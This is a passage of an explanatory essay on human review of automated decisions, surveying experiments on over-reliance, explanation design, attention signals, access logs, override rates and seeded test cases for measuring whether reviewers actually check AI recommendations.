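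In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend keeping a person involved in automated decisions, although they agree that this can combine the worst features of people and machines. They argue that catching errors is only one reason to include a person, who can also give reasons, treat the applicant with respect, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process down. A reviewer who spends five seconds on a case does none of these things, except perhaps take the blame. They think lawmakers should say which roles they want the person to fill, then regulate the whole arrangement so that the person can fill them.

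Johann Laux, another defender, accepts that reviewers may be biased or careless and wants institutions designed on that assumption. As the EDPS summarises the proposal, organisations would justify each system in a report, rotate its supervisors, have several people share decisions, publish tests of how well the oversight works, and answer for failures in court. This is close to Green's plan. The main difference is that Laux would keep human oversight as a safeguard, with checks around it, while Green would not let an agency rely on it until it had been shown to work.

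Green wrote about governments, and the requirement of democratic approval is hard to apply to a private bank or employer, though a regulator could still demand the evidence. The objection is also weaker against human review that an affected person requests. The independent reviewer who overturned Cigna's refusal of Nick van Terheyden's blood test had a specific complaint and the patient's medical record to read. Applicants would lose little if the routine signature on 5,760 cases a day were abolished, but without that kind of appeal they would have nobody to tell about a fact the software had missed.

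## Which changes lead reviewers to look

A reviewer can have the authority and training that the law requires and still miss most errors. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch errors needs an interface that makes them examine the case, and it needs to check that they do. In experiments, making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation has reduced over-reliance, and flagging a case without recommending an answer has made people think harder. Longer explanations have mostly made people agree with the AI more, even when it was wrong. Most of these experiments used paid volunteers, so they are better evidence of which designs to try than of how well those designs would work in a bank or hospital.

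### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions. *To trust or to think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them, including one that made people decide before they saw the AI's answer and one that made them wait for it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the answer and an explanation straight away, but participants liked them less. It also cites a 2022 study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

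Lower agreement helps only if people reject the AI's mistakes and keep its good advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Their counts show how often people gave way:

- When the person had been right and the AI was wrong, the person switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).
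- When the person had been wrong and the AI was right, the person switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

People switched to bad advice about as often as to good advice, even though they had all made their own decision before seeing it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether people would have done worse under that arrangement.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer also reveals only disagreements, so it doesn't catch mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share. Such mistakes may be common. In the same experiment, people had already answered wrongly in 58% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 29% of those it got right. Some may have chosen a different wrong answer from the AI's, but the questions that the AI got wrong were clearly harder for people too.

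*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The software then shows the two evaluations side by side, with the passages and policy clauses behind each of the AI's judgements. This design is sensible, but describing it doesn't show that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

The main drawback of having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is the extra time. If a reviewer needs four minutes to judge a case alone and one minute to check a recommendation, deciding first on 100 cases adds five hours. Requiring this for a random tenth of the cases would add half an hour. The organisation would also learn how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the recommendation, which the studies of triage nurses could not show.

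### When people read an explanation closely

Spillner and colleagues compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw a feature attribution as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

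In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Two things made them take longer:

- **Disagreement.** They took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.
- **Format.** Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Part of this difference is simply the time it takes to read a paragraph.

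In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation that told participants to choose the wrong option. About 87% missed it. Spillner and colleagues now consider this a badly designed test, because it involved the easiest student in the set and the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. The result still suggests that people rarely study the reasons for advice they already agree with.

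Reading more did not make people much better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%.

Overall, participants improved from 65.5% correct on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. They would have got about 73% right by following the AI every time.

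### Longer explanations and greater deference

An AI's explanation can do particular harm when the reviewer has soft information that the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for "personality fit", which counted most towards the correct answer. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

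Everyone decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Depending on the group, it came with no reasoning, one line of reasoning or three separate lines that reached the same answer.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, participant knows more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
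| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used their extra knowledge, but those who saw the AI's reasoning benefited less from it, by two or three decisions in 100. Part of this gap may exist because they were already more accurate without the extra knowledge, as the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people knew no more than the AI. Among people who knew more than the AI, those who saw its reasoning agreed with it more often, which is firmer evidence that the reasoning made them defer. Making their own decision first did not prevent this deference.

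Experienced evaluators showed a similar pattern in an experiment led by researchers at Harvard Business School. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw a recommendation were 19% more likely than those working alone to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when the recommendation was to reject the proposal. Evaluators who also saw written reasons were more likely to comply than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better.

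Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the written reasons cancelled the benefit of using AI. According to the conference abstract, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a version of the paper in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. It also reports that the reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Employers and lenders seldom discover that they have wrongly rejected an applicant.

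Making the AI's explanations less pushy may not solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions about strangers' incomes or students' results. The predictions appeared alone or with reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly across these four conditions. Written reasons made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though they learned after every choice whether they had been correct. The more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down.

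Professional knowledge seems to offer some protection against wrong AI explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with AI help. When the AI was wrong, lay participants' accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. Primary care doctors resisted wrong explanations better. The explanations helped them judge when to be confident but did not make them more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone did.

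These results concern reasons that the AI gives. None of the experiments tested requiring reviewers to interview the applicant and write down their own reasons, as the Zhejiang lender does.

### Flagging a case without giving an answer

An *attention signal* marks a decision as important but leaves the choice to the person making it, while an *action signal* specifies what to do. On a loan officer's screen, "stated income does not match payslip" would be an attention signal, and "decline" would be an action signal.

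INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a test with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. Each participant played some games with no help, some in which the AI showed the best move at critical moments, and some in which it only marked those moments as critical.

Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One player admitted to having become "lazy" and followed the signals without calculating. Attention signals made players slow down, and their later moves improved too. Attention signals gave strong players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, and weaker players a smaller share.

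A chess program can reliably identify critical moments because it can calculate the best move, but a lender's AI usually has no comparable way to identify which of its recommendations are wrong. It can flag conflicting documents or an unusual applicant, but it would not flag an applicant whose file is consistent but misleading.

Attention signals also tend to cause alert fatigue. Sepsis alerts are mostly attention signals, and doctors at Duke often ignored pop-ups but responded when a dedicated nurse phoned. In an emergency, an accurate action signal can be the better choice, because the few seconds an attention signal takes may matter more than the thought it prompts.

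### Showing people their own record

Showing people how often they and the AI have been right is another way to help them judge when to trust it. Chen, Luo and Sra tested this in their meal-planning experiment, using a chart that compared each participant's past performance with the AI's. The chart was one of six decision aids, each shown to 18 participants after they had answered alone and with the AI's suggestion.

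The chart significantly increased the researchers' measure of engagement. The paper's abstract says it also significantly improved accuracy, but the detailed results give a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The text and table are inconsistent about whether trust in the AI fell with this chart or with a different aid, in which the AI asked questions to make people reflect. That aid did not significantly improve accuracy either. Accuracy did improve significantly (p = 0.004) when participants saw the AI's confidence next to an estimate of their own. Each group was small, so all of these results need repeating.

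A short accuracy record can mislead. Someone who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 decisions. After 400 decisions, the range narrows to about 71–79%. A loan officer who sees "you 80%, AI 70%" after 20 cases might start overriding an AI that is more accurate than they are.

The organisation also needs to know the right answers. A bank may wait months to see whether a borrower repays, and it would have no repayment record for anyone it refused.

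### What access logs can show

An access log records when someone opened a case, a page or an explanation. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) gives log figures for a risk score at NYU Langone Health in New York. Doctors could see the score in a list of patients, hover over it for the factors behind it, or open a longer report on one patient. Over three weeks in 2020, lists with the score appeared 1,122 times and staff opened the reports 3,374 times, or about 160 times a day.

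That number needs a denominator. The model scored each patient every half hour and produced 109,913 predictions in its first ten days, so it was covering about 230 patients at a time:

109,913 ÷ (10 × 48) ≈ 229

Staff therefore opened roughly two reports a day for every three patients. They may have checked fewer than two-thirds of the patients, since several people may have opened the same report. The reports also contained vital signs, test results and medicines, so a doctor may have opened one for that information rather than the score. Neither count includes hovering, which let doctors see the explanation from the list.

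Logs from performance dashboards, which show clinicians data about their own work, give some idea of how use can vary. These dashboards do not recommend decisions on individual patients. Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice*, reviewed 18 of them, including these three:

| Dashboard | What the log showed |
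|---|---|
| Quality report for family doctors | 50% viewed it |
| Antibiotic prescribing | 28% of clinicians used it at least once in nine months |
| Feedback for hospital teams | 104 visits by 40 people in February, 55 visits by 30 people in April |

Most doctors surveyed about the quality report rated it good or very good, but a report can get favourable ratings even if half its intended readers never look at it.

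The antibiotic dashboard shows why comparing users with non-users can mislead. Clinicians who opened it prescribed antibiotics for 42% of respiratory infections, compared with 50% in the control group. Yet practices that had the dashboard did no better overall than practices without it. Perhaps careful prescribers were more likely to open it. The dashboard may also have helped its users a little. Only 28% of clinicians opened it, so even an eight-point drop in their prescribing rate would lower the average by only about two points, which a study could miss.

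The most useful log for an AI that makes recommendations would record whether the reviewer opened the explanation before deciding, and whether the recommendation later proved wrong. The organisation could then calculate how often reviewers opened the explanation when the recommendation was wrong.

### Time per case

How long a reviewer keeps an explanation open can rule out careful reading but cannot prove it. Three seconds is too short to read all of a 60-word explanation, but a reviewer who leaves it open for three minutes may have read it twice or been doing something else.

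Longer decisions aren't necessarily better either. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The gap is probably due to people taking longer over hard cases. A manager who compared reviewers by speed would therefore also need to compare how difficult their cases were.

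A compulsory delay makes the time spent on each case a less useful measure of whether reviewers read it. Chen, Gao and Liang disabled the decision buttons for five seconds to prevent rushed answers. If an employer did the same, every case would take at least five seconds, including those that nobody read.

### Why override rates mislead

An override rate shows how often reviewers disagree with the AI, but not whether they are right to. For example, if an AI gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, two teams could each override 40 of the 1,000, a rate of 4%, with very different results. One team overrides only errors and corrects 40 of them. The other chooses cases at random, and because only 5% of the AI's decisions are wrong, it corrects two errors on average and makes 38 correct decisions wrong.

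| | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 well-aimed overrides | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 random overrides | 2 | 38 | 86 |

If *c* is the share of overrides that are correct, then

errors left = 50 + 40 × (1 − 2*c*)

Overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. (This counts all errors equally. A hospital might accept several unnecessary urgent ratings to avoid missing one dying patient.)

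*When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which one kind of explanation led participants to override an AI more often but no more accurately. The AI predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted job-related words, because they suspected gender bias. An employer who counted only overrides might have concluded that the explanation had improved oversight.

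An organisation could tell the two teams apart by asking an independent expert to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. In the example, about 1% of the recommendations the well-aimed team accepted would be wrong, compared with 5% for the random team.

### What seeded cases reveal

If reviewers catch the planted error in 30 of 100 seeded cases, the best estimate of their detection rate is 30%. The usual 95% range is

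0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.09

The true rate is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. If real errors are about as noticeable as the seeded ones, reviewers would catch roughly 10 to 20 of the AI's 50 errors. The range would be wider if a few reviewers handled most of the seeded cases.

Comparing two interfaces takes more cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 errors with the old screen and 40 of 100 with a new one, the difference is ten percentage points with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 cases on each screen, the margin falls below seven points.

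The test also needs to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrides everything will catch every seeded error. If reviewers caught 30% of the 50 errors among the 1,000 decisions, they would correct 15, but wrongly overriding 2% of the 950 correct recommendations would create 19 new errors.

A good seeded case contains a mistake that the AI could plausibly make and that the reviewer could find. For instance, the income on the screen could be £4,600 when the attached payslips show £46,000. Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction was a poor seed because a reviewer has no reason to search an explanation for instructions. Very obvious mistakes would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

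An organisation that seeds errors must also intercept the resulting decisions before they affect anyone. A lender can invent an applicant and cancel the result. In a live emergency department, an invented patient could take a nurse's attention from a real one. A hospital could use old records in a training session instead, but nurses who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual. No employer seems to have published results from seeding errors into hiring, lending or insurance queues, so it is unclear how well this works over months.

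### Gaming, surveillance and workload

Once a measure affects pay or discipline, staff have a reason to satisfy it without doing the work it represents:

| Measure | How to satisfy it without careful review |
|---|---|
| Access log | Open the explanation and close it again |
| Time per case | Leave the case open while doing something else |
| Override rate | Override cases that nobody is likely to question |
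| Seeded cases | Warn colleagues, or learn to recognise the fake files |

Staff at the German bank had already used such a workaround, changing applicants' details to turn a refusal into an approval. Using several measures together makes them harder to game. If a reviewer opens every explanation but misses most of the seeded errors, they are either not reading the explanations or not understanding them, and the manager can ask which.

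Detailed logs also record each employee's pace and breaks, so reviewers may reasonably see them as surveillance. If they expect punishment for every missed error, they may override too often to protect themselves. Individual scores are usually too uncertain to justify punishment. For a reviewer who catches three of ten seeded errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a ranking based on ten cases each would mostly reflect chance. Managers can avoid much of the problem by reporting results for whole teams, telling staff in advance that the queue contains test cases, and using the results to find faults in the interface or the quota.

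The checks also take time. At four minutes each, reviewers spend nearly seven hours on 100 seeded cases, and an independent expert would need about 27 hours to decide a sample of 400. Changes to the interface can take more time because they apply every day. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case can finish 120 in eight hours. A new step that adds one minute per case cuts that to 96, so the organisation would need a quarter more reviewers to handle the same number of cases. If it adds the step but keeps the quota at 120, reviewers will have to rush or skip something.
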